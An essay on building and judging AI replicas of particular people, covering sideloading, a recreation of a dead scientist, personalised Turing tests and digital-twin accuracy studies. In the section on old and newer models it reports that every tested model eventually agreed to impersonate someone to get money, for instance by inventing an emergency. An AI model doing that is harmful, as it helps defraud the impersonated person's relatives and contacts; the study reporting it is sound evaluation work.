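Gwern also argues that a few measurements of a person can predict many others, because personal traits are correlated. In twin studies, genetic differences account for about half of the variation in the average trait, and the part of the genome that varies between people takes up little storage. But identical twins with the same genome and usually the same upbringing still have different memories, make different choices and marry different people. A builder with one twin's genome and a full account of her childhood home would know a lot about both sisters, but not enough to describe either completely.

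### Identifying her and reconstructing her

A company might correctly point out that a few facts from the letters are enough to single the woman out from everyone else alive. Picking one person out of about 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information (log₂ 8,000,000,000), and a pool ten times as large would take only three or four more. Her date of birth, village and profession might provide enough.

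Sandberg happens to get the same number from a different calculation. Measuring each of the five broad personality traits to the nearest 1% would give ten billion possible profiles, and specifying one takes about 33 bits. He doesn't think such a profile would reproduce anyone. Two people could have identical scores but hold different political views, speak different languages and remember different lives.

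The same formula applies to identifying a person and reconstructing her, but N, the number of candidates, is different. Identifying her means picking from a list of people who exist, while reconstructing her means picking from all the people who could have existed. Identifying information is like a library shelfmark. A few letters and digits are enough to find one book among millions, but if the only copy has burned, nobody can work out the book's text from them.

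The table puts the quantities side by side.

| What the information covers | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which of 8 billion people she is | 33 |
| Two letters a week for forty years | About 12 million |
| Lenin's collected writings, after compression | About 70 million |
| What a person remembers after 70 years, by Landauer's estimate | About 1.4 billion |
| Everything she could express in 80 years, at Zheng and Meister's rate | About 25 billion |
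| Her wiring, with Sandberg's 90% tolerance | About 20 million billion |

The last two rows allow a rough test of the optimists' case. A complete record of her behavior over 80 years could hold at most about 25 billion bits, so it could be enough only if less than about one part in 800,000 of Sandberg's total for her wiring mattered. The optimists may well be right that so little of it matters, but no one keeps a complete record, and much of what people do is repetition. As Sandberg says, someone who has noticed one of her verbal habits learns little from hearing it again.

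### What a model can fill in and what it has to invent

The replica's builders have much more than the letters to work with, because the language model already contains a general picture of people. Statisticians would call this picture a prior, meaning what one expects before seeing evidence about the particular case. A good prior can fill in a great deal that the letters leave out. If they mention a convent school, the model can infer that she knew certain prayers, and it can infer that she found bereavement painful even if no letter says so. It can also combine clues that a human reader would miss.

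The prior can't settle a question on which people like her differ and her letters are silent. Let A and B be two possible versions of the woman. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | letters) / P(B | letters) = [P(letters | A) / P(letters | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both versions would have written the same letters, the first fraction on the right equals 1. The letters then don't change the odds, and the model can rely only on what is common among such women. Suppose she never wrote about life support, and 70% of women with her background and beliefs would refuse it. The most likely answer is that she would refuse. If she was one of the other 30%, the replica will be wrong, and it may well explain its refusal in phrases she used.

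These gaps add up. If the letters leave twenty yes-or-no matters open, and we assume for simplicity that these are independent of one another, then 2²⁰, or about a million, different possible women would have written the same letters. If the replica gives the answer that is 70% likely each time, its chance of being right about all twenty is less than one in a thousand. The resulting person is almost certainly not her, even though each guess is sensible. A diary that leaves out a childhood memory presents the same problem, because a model can supply a typical childhood but not hers.

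Gwern gives a reasonable answer to some of this, arguing that something a person can't recall can hardly be crucial to who she is, and that if a forgotten event shaped her, its effects will be visible anyway. His example is someone whose abusive parents left her unable to form romantic relationships. The record will show the part that matters, which is that she had no such relationships.

The argument works for situations that arose. But a woman may also have no relationships on record because the man she loved died young and nobody else measured up to him. Both women leave the same record for forty years. If a kind widower moves in next door, one of them might be frightened and the other delighted. A replica built from the record could respond either way, and the builder would have no reason to prefer one response.

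Archives can also mislead, because people choose what to put in them. One reader of *The case for lifelogging as life extension* suggests recording a flattering version of oneself, in the hope that people in the future will revive somebody slightly better. Most people do something like this without planning to. A woman might write patiently to her sister and complain only on the telephone. If the builders have only her letters, a replica more patient than she was will fit the record better than an accurate one.

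### Sideloading

Turchin and Sitelew describe how a living person can build a replica of himself with an ordinary language model. They call the method sideloading, a term from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. Turchin wrote down facts about himself and put them into the model's prompt, the most predictive first. Age, birthplace, nationality, gender and mother tongue come near the top, and the name of a literature teacher comes far down. A telephone number he has forgotten has no predictive value. He recommends starting with a hundred facts, preferably five hundred.

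By the summer of 2024 his file of facts had grown to about 300,000 tokens. A second file of some 800,000 tokens, mostly fifteen years of diaries, served as long-term memory. The model also had samples of his chat messages to imitate his style, and about thirty general rules for using this material. He then questioned the replica repeatedly, adding facts when it got one wrong and rules or examples when it sounded wrong.

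Turchin and Sitelew claim that this method produces a relatively good model quickly, with most of the results achieved after about a month of work. Turchin estimates that the replica got about 70% of the facts right and captured 20% of his manner and personality, which he calls "vibe". It produced almost none of the original insights he would hope for from himself. He also estimates that he has written down 10% of the memories he could put into words, or about 1,000 pages out of an assumed 10,000. He based the 10,000 figure partly on the length of famous memoirs such as Casanova's.

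A short list of facts plausibly achieves a lot, but a generic baseline already uses the most predictive ones, such as age and nationality. These quickly make a general model answer like a man of Turchin's age and country. The facts that distinguish him from other such men come later, and each adds less. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret, because Turchin says he knew which questions to expect and had already written down the answers. None of this was held-out data, and he doesn't report the same model's score without his files.

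The failures he lists are more informative, because several show the prior overriding the evidence. The replica was cruder and more aggressive than he is, apparently because the model associates these traits with men of his age and nationality, and it made up memories of vulgar acts to match. It got names wrong even when the correct ones were in the prompt. When he asked it to predict a new fact about him, its answers were "plausible but generic". It also traced his interest in transhumanism, the movement to extend human life and abilities with technology, to events in kindergarten, an explanation he found logical but had never thought of himself. The file isn't enough to tell whether this explanation is a real discovery or just a story consistent with the recorded facts.

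Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. They can take in more text and follow it more closely, but that only helps with facts that are in the files.

The method also depends on having the original there to correct errors. Turchin and Sitelew expect a replica of a friend or a dead person to be much rougher. Even a living original is an imperfect judge, because he may pick up the replica's way of speaking while he works on it, and some of the growing resemblance would then come from changes in him. Some of Turchin's advice also makes the record less accurate on purpose. He suggests adding a few obviously false facts, such as having seen a pink elephant in the sky, so that people can deny any embarrassing fact in the file if it leaks.

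### The recreation of Igor Kiriluk

A project that began in January 2026 applied sideloading to Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist and transhumanist organiser who had died suddenly in September 2022, aged 47. The builder had about 2,000 pages of his private messages and 1,300 pages of his scientific publications. His mother agreed to the project and contributed memories, recordings and photographs. The material came to about 4,000 pages, or 3 million tokens. Kiriluk never kept a diary, so there was almost no direct record of the thoughts he kept to himself.

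The replica is more elaborate than a chatbot with a long prompt. Each reply goes through about 25 steps. One language model plans the reply, another writes it, and the first edits the draft to remove anything that sounds like AI. The software also restarts itself every half hour to select its next action, and it writes articles and sends messages. The replica has a virtual garden and a ginger cat, which his mother asked for.

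Kiriluk's closest friend rated the replica's quality as quite high and said it conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately. But its builder calls it an approximation. He says it often forgets things and keeps returning to an unfinished dissertation, and he has to correct it by hand every day. Some other people who knew Kiriluk reacted badly, mostly because of their religious beliefs or views about consciousness.

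One would expect 2,000 pages of messages to preserve style, slang and interests, but the software has to get the rest from somewhere else. It chooses bodily complaints and states of mind partly at random from weighted lists, and a rule prevents it from repeating one too soon. After it mentions one particular ailment, for example, it can't mention it again for 25 messages. The real man had the ailment, but he didn't notice it on that schedule. A visitor can't tell which of the replica's complaints come from the archive and which come from the lists.

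The replica also changes as people talk to it. After every conversation, the software updates a list of facts that takes priority over the original archive. This stopped the replica from promising to finish an article that had come out months before, as early versions kept doing. But after 22 days, the stored memory of its own conversations took up 1.8 megabytes, compared with 4.2 megabytes for the archive about Kiriluk. If that continues, most of the replica's stored memory will soon come from its own conversations. A copy from the first day would therefore give a better test of how close the replica is to Kiriluk.

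### Digital ghosts and reconstructive uploading

The philosopher Eric Steinhart anticipated much of this design in *Survival as a Digital Ghost* (2007), which describes a program with two parts. The "diary" is a timeline of everything devices and documents have recorded about a person. The "animator" tries to recreate her point of view on any chosen day, perhaps by starting with a generic psychological model and tuning it with the diary. A weak animator would only answer questions from the diary, while the strongest imaginable one would simulate her whole body and brain.

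Steinhart pointed out that a faithful ghost must ignore some of what is in its files. A woman of seventy has forgotten most of her childhood, so a ghost of her at that age has to leave out the detailed childhood records in her diary. Turchin's replica, by contrast, could consult all the facts about him at once, and he noticed that it sometimes understood him better than he did because of this. A judge should be suspicious of a candidate that remembers a person's letters better than that person would have.

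For a ghost of about 2026, Steinhart imagined a small wearable device that would record a person's location, voice, purchases, reading and heart rate for most of her life. Kiriluk's builder had chat logs, articles and two long videos. Steinhart's ghost of 2056 would get its data from electrodes in the brain and use it to update a model of that brain every day. At that point it is no longer a data-built replica and is becoming an emulation. So even in this optimistic forecast, the closest likeness depends on access to the brain.

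Chalmers uses the term "reconstructive uploading" for rebuilding a person from records such as brain scans, medical data, genetic material, writings, video and the testimony of people who knew her. He thinks it is not out of the question that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could reconstruct much of the person from them. Human brains all work in roughly similar ways, so even limited information might rule out many possibilities about how hers worked. With extensive video and detailed brain images, a superintelligence might in principle build something close to a functional isomorph, a system with the same pattern of internal causes and effects as the original.

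Chalmers then asks whether a functional isomorph of Einstein, rebuilt from records, would be Einstein. A pessimist would say that at best a copy of Einstein had survived. An optimist would compare it to Einstein waking from a long coma. Chalmers is undecided here too, though he thinks that if there are no deep further facts about survival, reconstruction might be reasonably close in value to ordinary survival. He plans to keep writing about the subject, in the hope that someone in the future will reconstruct him.

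All of this assumes a nearly perfect reconstruction, and the woman's letters contain far too little information for one. Chalmers also raises a difficulty that is worse for letters than for scans. If he had an identical twin, a reconstruction of him would in effect be a reconstruction of the twin too. A defender could reply that the builders used his scans, so the causal link runs to him. With letters, there are a million "twins" who would have written the same pages. The causal link still runs to the real woman, because she wrote the letters, but it conveys only what she wrote, and everything else about the replica could belong to any of the others.

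### Asking while she is alive

Steinhart suggests that people play through scenarios, such as buying a car, in something like a video game while software records and analyses their choices. This would help more than another thousand letters, because a builder can choose situations in which the possible versions of a person would act differently. Stimulating a neuron has the same advantage over only watching it. In the example with twenty unsettled matters, twenty honest answers would reduce the million possible women to one, whereas another decade of letters about the garden might not rule out any of them.

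Anyone who wants a good replica of herself should therefore give a model her letters, find the topics on which its predictions about her are least certain, and answer questions about those topics. She might start with money, medical care and which relatives she trusts, because errors there would do the most harm.

The dead woman can no longer do this, but the judge can still find out which of the replica's answers come from her. Turchin and Sitelew list as an advantage of their method that it keeps the facts in ordinary text files, where a reader can trace them. The judge should ask the company for the passages behind each important answer, then have it remove those passages and ask the question again. If the replica says that she would have wanted the house sold, but nothing in forty years of letters bears on the house, the answer is a guess about women like her, and the judge should weigh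 it as one.

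## Conversation tests judged by people who knew the original

The woman's daughter, friends and former colleagues remember things she never wrote down, and the judge can use these memories to test both candidates. The standard method is the personalised Turing test from level 6a of the 2008 roadmap. We can call the people who question a candidate "interrogators", as Turing did, because the judge who reaches the final verdict may not be one of them.

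The organiser still has to choose the interrogators, the length of the conversation, the topics and the comparison. Brunet argues that any result reflects the interrogator and the procedure as well as the candidate. A company that needs its replica to pass could probably arrange it by choosing a neighbour as the interrogator and limiting the conversation to three minutes about the weather.

### Choosing the comparison

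In the simplest version, the interrogator has one conversation and decides whether the other party is the person or a machine. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 such conversations for *IMPersona*. They built replicas of 12 people from their message histories and recruited 114 interrogators, each of whom knew the person being imitated at least slightly. An interrogator typed for three minutes with either the real person or a replica, starting from a suggested topic, then rated the other party from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Delays in the replicas' messages imitated the real person's typing speed.

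Some replicas were commercial models with a sample of the person's chats in the prompt. The others were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, fine-tuned on the person's messages. Most replicas also had memory software, which condensed years of messages into summaries of events and habits, then looked up the relevant ones during the chat. The pass rate is the share of chats in which the interrogator decided the other party was human.

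| Who was answering | Chats | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full history, no memory | 93 | 42.1% |
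| Llama, fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 108 | 44.4% |
| The real person | 285 | 70.5% |

The prompted models had the facts about the person but sounded too polished and too enthusiastic. A much smaller model did as well as the best prompted model after training on only 500 examples. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning on more messages. The memory software added 2.3 points to the best model's pass rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

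The last row is the most useful for a judge. Interrogators took the real person for a machine in 84 of 285 chats, so the proper ceiling for a replica is 70.5%. The best replica scored 44.4%, or 0.63 of that ceiling. Normalised accuracy makes the same correction to scores for answers to questions.

But a ratio like this depends on how suspicious the interrogators are. If they accepted everybody, the replica and the real person would both pass every time and the ratio would be 1, although the test would have measured nothing. Brunet therefore starts from how often interrogators are right. His "distinguishing advantage" is twice their accuracy minus one, ignoring the sign, so it is 0 if they are guessing and 1 if they can always tell. With equal numbers of chats with the real person and the best replica, Shi and colleagues' interrogators would have been right 63% of the time, which is better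 than guessing but gives an advantage of only 0.26.

However, the interrogators were choosing between a machine and the friend. One who answered "machine" may have noticed something mechanical rather than something unlike the friend, and one who answered "human" may have noticed only that the messages sounded human. The test needs a human impostor to distinguish sounding human from sounding like the friend.

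In a game run by Wellyanto and colleagues, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two friends at once, one of whom is imitating the other, and then has to say which is which. Ten groups of three friends played three rounds each. Interrogators picked the right person in 17 of the 30 rounds, barely better than chance. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a test to decide whether a candidate is a particular person, because the impostor fooled the interrogator in the other 13 rounds despite being a different person with different memories.

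They then replaced one player with a replica of the lead author that could draw on 434,085 messages from about a decade of his chats, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends chose the replica over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds. When the real author played against the replica, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds, an advantage of 0.30. This is close to the figure for the three-minute chats, even though the replica's pass rate of 35% looks much worse than 44.4%. Anyone who compares pass rates from tests with different formats can easily rank the candidates wrongly.

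With only 20 rounds, the author's lead could also be luck. The results are compatible with a true pass rate for the replica of anywhere from about 18% to 57%. If the true rate were 35%, a test would need about 85 independent rounds to have a four-in-five chance of showing that friends do better than guessing. A company could therefore run a very small test, find no significant difference, and announce that friends can't tell its replica from the original. Some conditions may also have helped the replica and others the author, since the author was typing in two chats at once and the interrogators had already seen the replica's messages in an earlier round.

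### Choosing the interrogators

Strangers' judgments of a replica can be misleading. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one volunteer's 72,652 private messages, spanning about ten years, to build five replicas of him. They then asked him and each replica 60 questions. Half were everyday conversation, such as what news he had seen recently, and half asked for his opinions and preferences. Seven friends who had known him for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely they were to be his. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile of his education, work and background.

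The volunteer's friends ranked his own answers first more often than any replica's. The strangers significantly preferred one replica's answers to his. That replica was an ordinary language model that had access to a store of his past messages but was not fine-tuned, and replicas of that type did worst with his friends.

The generic baseline probably explains much of this. Someone who has read only a profile can judge an answer only by whether a man like that would give it, and a language model is very good at producing such answers. The real man sometimes gives an odd answer, which strangers count against him but which may be how his friends recognise him.

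An earlier experiment with the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests that knowing someone's work helps people tell that person's answers from a model's, though less than one might expect. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on Dennett's writings. The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on his work were right 51% of the time; the researchers had predicted 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%, and people without that background scored close to chance. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

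These experts had probably learnt about Dennett mainly from the same kind of material as the model. They could check whether an answer fitted his published views, but the model could, in effect, do the same. A friend who had sailed with him or argued with him over dinner would have known things about him that weren't in the training data.

Working with someone doesn't seem to be enough to reliably recognize their replica either. Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024), in *The Wade Test*, trained an AI on a chief executive's past communications and asked the firm's employees to tell its answers from the executive's. The employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time.

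In Shi and colleagues' experiment, interrogators were more accurate if they texted the person often or had a lot of experience with AI. Friends and siblings who seldom texted the person struggled, so emotional closeness is not the best guide to choosing an interrogator. If a replica of a woman is tested through letters, a cousin who corresponded with her for thirty years may be a better interrogator than a daughter who saw her every Sunday, though the daughter would be the better choice for a test of speech.

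Even the best interrogator knows only part of a person. When Wellyanto and colleagues built an early version of their replica of a man from his family messages alone, it was polite and reserved, while a version built only from his dating-app messages was aggressively flirtatious. If only a woman's children question a candidate, they can establish whether it behaves as she did with them, and a replica trained mostly on her letters to them will have an unfair advantage. The interrogators should come from different parts of her life, and the judge should look at each interrogator's results separately before averaging them.

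Interrogators may also have a stake in the answer. A grieving husband may want to believe that the emulation or replica is his wife, while a son may not want to because he stands to lose the house. People's views about AI matter too. Choudhury and colleagues found that employees rated an answer as less helpful when they believed it came from the AI, whoever had written it. So the organiser should hide the source of each answer and ask interrogators whether it came from the original person, rather than whether it is a good answer.

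### Choosing the length and the topics

Shi and colleagues' three-minute chats contained about six messages on average, roughly three from each side. From three messages, a judge can notice someone's punctuation but can hardly learn what they would do about a dying parent, so a candidate can pass such a test on manner alone.

In the ten-minute games, too, people relied mainly on manner. When Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the all-human groups afterwards, most said they had judged by word choice, typing habits such as emojis and odd spellings, and how organised or sociable the other player seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, which had little chance to come up because every round was about an imaginary emergency, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Questions like what the interrogator had received for a birthday are among the best for deciding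 whether a candidate is the woman, but the rules forbade them because they would have made the game too easy.

A replica can make more kinds of mistake in a longer conversation. Some of the author's friends noticed that the same greeting appeared three times in the same format, or that a favourite phrase came up too early. One insulted the other player's competence and became suspicious when the player didn't push back. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. That exchange was visible to the replica, but it didn't follow up on it.

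Different methods of building a replica also fail on different topics. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly helped with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter, while retrieving old messages helped more with questions about opinions. Replicas that combined the two did best. Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Adding memory to their best model raised its score on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7, but lowered its score on impersonal ones from 3.48 to 3.19, partly because the model brought up remembered details where they didn't belong. A test that covers only small talk or only opinions will therefore favor replicas built by one method.

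A more detailed answer can also be wrong. In Guo and colleagues' study, three of the volunteer's replicas gave different answers when asked what films he liked. One named mysteries and science fiction, another preferred action and fantasy, especially *The Lord of the Rings*, and a third chose science fiction such as *Interstellar*. All three answers are plausible, but they suggest rather different tastes, and an interrogator who had never discussed films with the volunteer would have to judge them by their phrasing.

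A replica can reproduce someone's phrasing without reproducing their judgement. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) uses 1,656 video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they had liked each other. The researchers built a model of each person from that person's other calls, let the models of two people talk, and tried to predict the ratings. Training a model on a person's speech did not improve its predictions of whom that person would like.

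More source material doesn't help indefinitely either. Guo and colleagues gave their strongest replica increasing amounts of recent messages, from one year's worth up to ten. Its answers came closer to the volunteer's until it had about eight years of messages, then levelled off and got slightly worse, perhaps because the oldest messages no longer sounded like him. Software measured the similarity by counting overlapping words, and no friend judged the answers. The test also involved only one man, so the eight-year figure may not hold for other people.

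The popular test of asking about current events or local weather does not suit a replica of someone who has died. Shi and colleagues report that interrogators reliably exposed replicas by asking about things like the latest Super Bowl halftime show or the weather where the friend was. A living friend would know the answers but someone who had died would not, so a candidate that knows last week's football results must have learnt them after the original's death. The test is also out of date, because a builder can now connect a replica to a search engine.

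Brunet found no published study in which people talked to a replica for weeks or months to see when they would detect it. He recommends controlling the number of exchanges separately from the time they take, since ten exchanges over six months test something different from ten thousand in a week. Many exchanges expose contradictions, while a long period can show that a candidate never tires of a subject, never holds a grudge or never changes its mind.

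### Old models and newer ones

All these tests used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Shi and colleagues' best replica had 8 billion parameters, and their commercial models date from 2024. Guo and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, which is smaller. Wellyanto and colleagues published in November 2026, but their replica ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired. Friends do not appear to have judged a replica built on one of today's leading models in any published test.

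A judge should therefore assume that a current replica could pass more often than 44.4% of the time. Later models have also done better in general Turing tests. Wellyanto and colleagues cite tests in which interrogators took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games and the later GPT-4.5 in 73%, though the two tests had different formats. Newer models will probably also avoid more of the giveaways that friends noticed, such as too many emojis and too much enthusiasm.

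If a cheap replica can pass as a friend in a short chat, the AI system that used to manage the woman's affairs should no longer accept a familiar manner as proof of who is giving it instructions. Every model that Shi and colleagues tested eventually went along with impersonating someone to get money, for instance by inventing an emergency.

### Memories that nobody can check

Shared memories are better evidence than manner, but interrogators are surprisingly forgiving about them. In Shi and colleagues' study, a replica told one interrogator that it had bought and sold an expensive camera and used to take photographs, mostly of friends. The interrogator said this was news and noted that the friend had never seemed interested in photography, but still decided that the other party was human and gave it 6 out of 7. The reaction is reasonable, since most people have old hobbies their friends never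 heard about, but it means a replica can invent a past with little risk of being caught.

A correct memory is stronger evidence when the software could not have gotten it from a record. If the woman described her wedding in a letter, the replica can describe it too, and a correct answer shows only that the software can find the letter. If she and her oldest friend once got lost in the fog on a hill and neither wrote about it, the replica's data won't include it. A good emulation might remember the fog, so a correct answer is strong evidence that some of what was in her brain was preserved.

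The original probably never told anyone most of what she remembered. If the emulation says that she nearly left her husband in 1987, no judge can confirm or deny it. Physical evidence can occasionally settle such a claim. Suppose the emulation says that she hid her mother's ring behind a loose brick in the cellar. If the judge finds the ring there, and nobody else knew about it, that is better evidence than any number of pleasant conversations. But few private memories can be checked this way, and testing those few provides little evidence about whether the rest are accurate.

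The interrogators' memories can be wrong too. If her friend remembers fog and the emulation remembers rain, one of them is mistaken, and the judge can't tell which without a photograph or a diary. Interrogators also give answers away. Someone who asks "Do you remember how frightened we were on that hill?" has already supplied the hill and the fear, and fortune-tellers can seem to know their clients from even smaller hints.

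### A protocol for testing her candidates

A test that avoids most of these problems would take several weeks and some preparation.

1. The judge fixes the reference date and the pass mark in advance, and sets aside some of her letters as held-out data before the company builds the replica. Each candidate takes part as an unaltered copy, so that it can't learn about her from one interrogator and repeat it to the next.

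2. About a dozen interrogators take part, drawn from her family, friends and work, and chosen for how much they talked or wrote to her. A few strangers do the same test. If they do as well as her friends, everyone is probably detecting machines in general and not differences from her.

3. Before meeting any candidate, each interrogator writes down ten memories shared with her that are not in the company's archive, with the answers. The judge keeps those that a photograph, a held-out letter or a second witness confirms. Somebody who doesn't know the answers then asks the questions, and mixes in a few about events that never happened.

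4. Each interrogator talks to each candidate for at least an hour at a time, on several occasions over a month. The topics include disagreements, bad news and old quarrels, and some questions come up again weeks later to see how much the answers vary.

5. The interrogators also compare the candidates with the original under the same conditions. A living original can simply join the sessions without being identified. For the dead woman, the judge gives each candidate a letter that she received and asks for a reply, then shows interrogators that reply beside her real one from the held-out letters.

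6. The same sessions include a friend or relative imitating her, and the company's language model without her letters. A candidate that does no better than the imitator has not shown that it is anything more than a good imitation.

Comparing letters is a weaker test than conversation because the judge can't ask follow-up questions. Brunet notes that in some general Turing tests, judges who took no part in the conversation did worse than chance. The judge should therefore give less weight to a pass on the letters than to a failure.

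The results should state separately how often interrogators thought a candidate was a machine, how often they thought it was someone other than her, and how many shared memories the candidate got right. They should include the best interrogator's score as well as the average. If the daughter is right every time and everyone else is guessing, the average alone won't show that somebody can tell. She may have been lucky, though. With twelve interrogators making eight either-or choices each, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them will get seven or more right by guessing, so the judge should test the best one again with new material.

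The memory questions need a ceiling too, because the woman herself would have forgotten some of these events. The judge can estimate it by having pairs of living friends about her age question each other in the same way. If they recall seven out of ten events on average, a candidate that recalls seven has done as well as could be expected. A candidate that never answers "I don't remember", even about the events that never happened, warrants further examination.

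## Tests of answers and decisions

A candidate can sound exactly like the woman and still disagree with her about money, medicine or God. To check for such differences, a judge can withhold from its builder some answers she gave while she was alive, ask the candidate the same questions, and count the matches. No human emulation exists, so all the evidence from such tests comes from data-built replicas. Researchers usually build these from data on living volunteers, who can answer the same questions for comparison, and call them "digital twins".

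### Attitudes and money

In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that replicas built from interviews matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. They have since rerun the simulations with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the same kind of replica reached 87%.

An AI interviewer talked to each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours, beginning with the story of their life. The participants then answered the survey and played five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to give a stranger. To make sure the replicas weren't just repeating what people had said, the researchers compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 that overlapped. They then gave the model different material about each person and asked it to answer as that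 person.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The most common or average answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Replica given demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Replica given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Replica given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Replica given both | 72.8% | 0.29 |
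| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, the replica with both kinds of material had a normalised accuracy of 0.92 and closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic replica's accuracy and the person's own consistency. It agreed with its original more often (73%) than with a model told nothing about anyone (64%). So a replica can capture a good deal of what is particular to a person's attitudes.

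Two hours of interview and a long questionnaire did not improve predictions of how people played the games, and the replicas chose the most profitable option more often than people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not what they do when money or reputation is at stake. The AI system managing the woman's affairs should account for this, since many of the orders it receives will be about money. A replica that reproduces her opinions on taxation may still wrongly predict how much she would lend her nephew.

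Three of the authors cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, though they collected the data before founding it.

### Questions unlike those in the file

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for building replicas. Over four sessions, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. The researchers held back 88 questions, most of them from classic experiments on errors of judgement, and built each replica from the person's answers to the rest. The replicas matched people's answers to the held-back questions with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for the people themselves when they answered again two weeks later, so the replicas' normalised accuracy was about 0.88.

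This measure gives partial credit for near misses. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her replica answers 6, the replica scores 0.83. A score of 71.7% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The original test also didn't include a replica built only from demographic facts.

Many of the same researchers then ran a much harder test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. The researchers compared four sources of answers.

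| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had replicas that did the same. It is about 0.2, no stronger than the correlation between height and intelligence. The model's accuracy was 0.002 higher with hundreds of answers than with 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance.

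Peng and colleagues name five distortions behind these results. In "insufficient individuation", replicas stay too close to the underlying model; their answers were closer to those of a replica given no information than to those of their own originals. In "stereotyping", replicas rely on demographic facts instead of the richer material. "Representation bias" means they match some groups better than others. "Ideological biases" skew their answers in particular directions; the replicas expressed more trust in other people and less objection to online advertising than their originals did. In "hyper-rationality", the replicas' answers included facts that their originals didn't know and avoided mistakes that their originals made.

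The last distortion has an exception involving people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected for them. Replicas showed this tendency strongly in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the famous version. A judge should therefore write new questions instead of borrowing well-known ones.

Better models alone may not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation in any setting was 0.232. Park and colleagues used a later model, but I think the two results differ more because of the questions than because of the models.

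Their survey covers religion, politics and family, which people also discuss when they tell their life story. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Most of Peng and colleagues' questions were less closely related to anything in the file.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also got good results on questions similar to the data used to build their replicas. They built replicas of 500 people from a German survey that asks the same people every year about work, family, spending and how they use their time, then tested the replicas on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, on a measure that gives credit for near misses, and the best correlation was 0.59. A likely reason is that a held-out question in a household survey closely resembles some of the other questions.

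Beyond a certain point, the amount of material matters less than its relevance. Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, and survey accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that a selection of closely related facts predicted personality answers nearly as well as everything they had. So if a company says it trained the woman's replica on two million words, the judge should ask how many of them bear on the decision at hand.

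### Why good scores and weak individuality go together

Suppose people's answers to some question have a standard deviation of one point, meaning that they typically differ from the average by about a point. If a builder's evidence about people correlates with their answers at r, then for someone whose evidence is z standard deviations above the average, the best linear prediction is an answer r × z points above the average. The typical error falls from 1 point, when the builder predicts the average for everyone, to √(1 − r²) points.

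With a correlation of 0.2, the replica contains real information about the individual, but its typical error is 0.98, only 2% smaller than if it had given everyone the average answer. Even with a correlation of 0.59, the error is only about 19% smaller. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a replica has captured a particular person.

By the same formula, if the correlation is 0.2, the best prediction for someone two points above the average is only 0.4 points above it, which is 1.6 points too low. A builder who wants the lowest average error would therefore make every replica closer to the average than the person it copies. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the replicas' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

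A narrower spread of answers than humans give is sensible in a forecast but a defect in a copy. Spreading the answers out does not fix it. When Zhang and Ma adjusted their replicas' answers to match the spread of human ones, the group looked more lifelike, but the answers correlated less with those of the right individuals.

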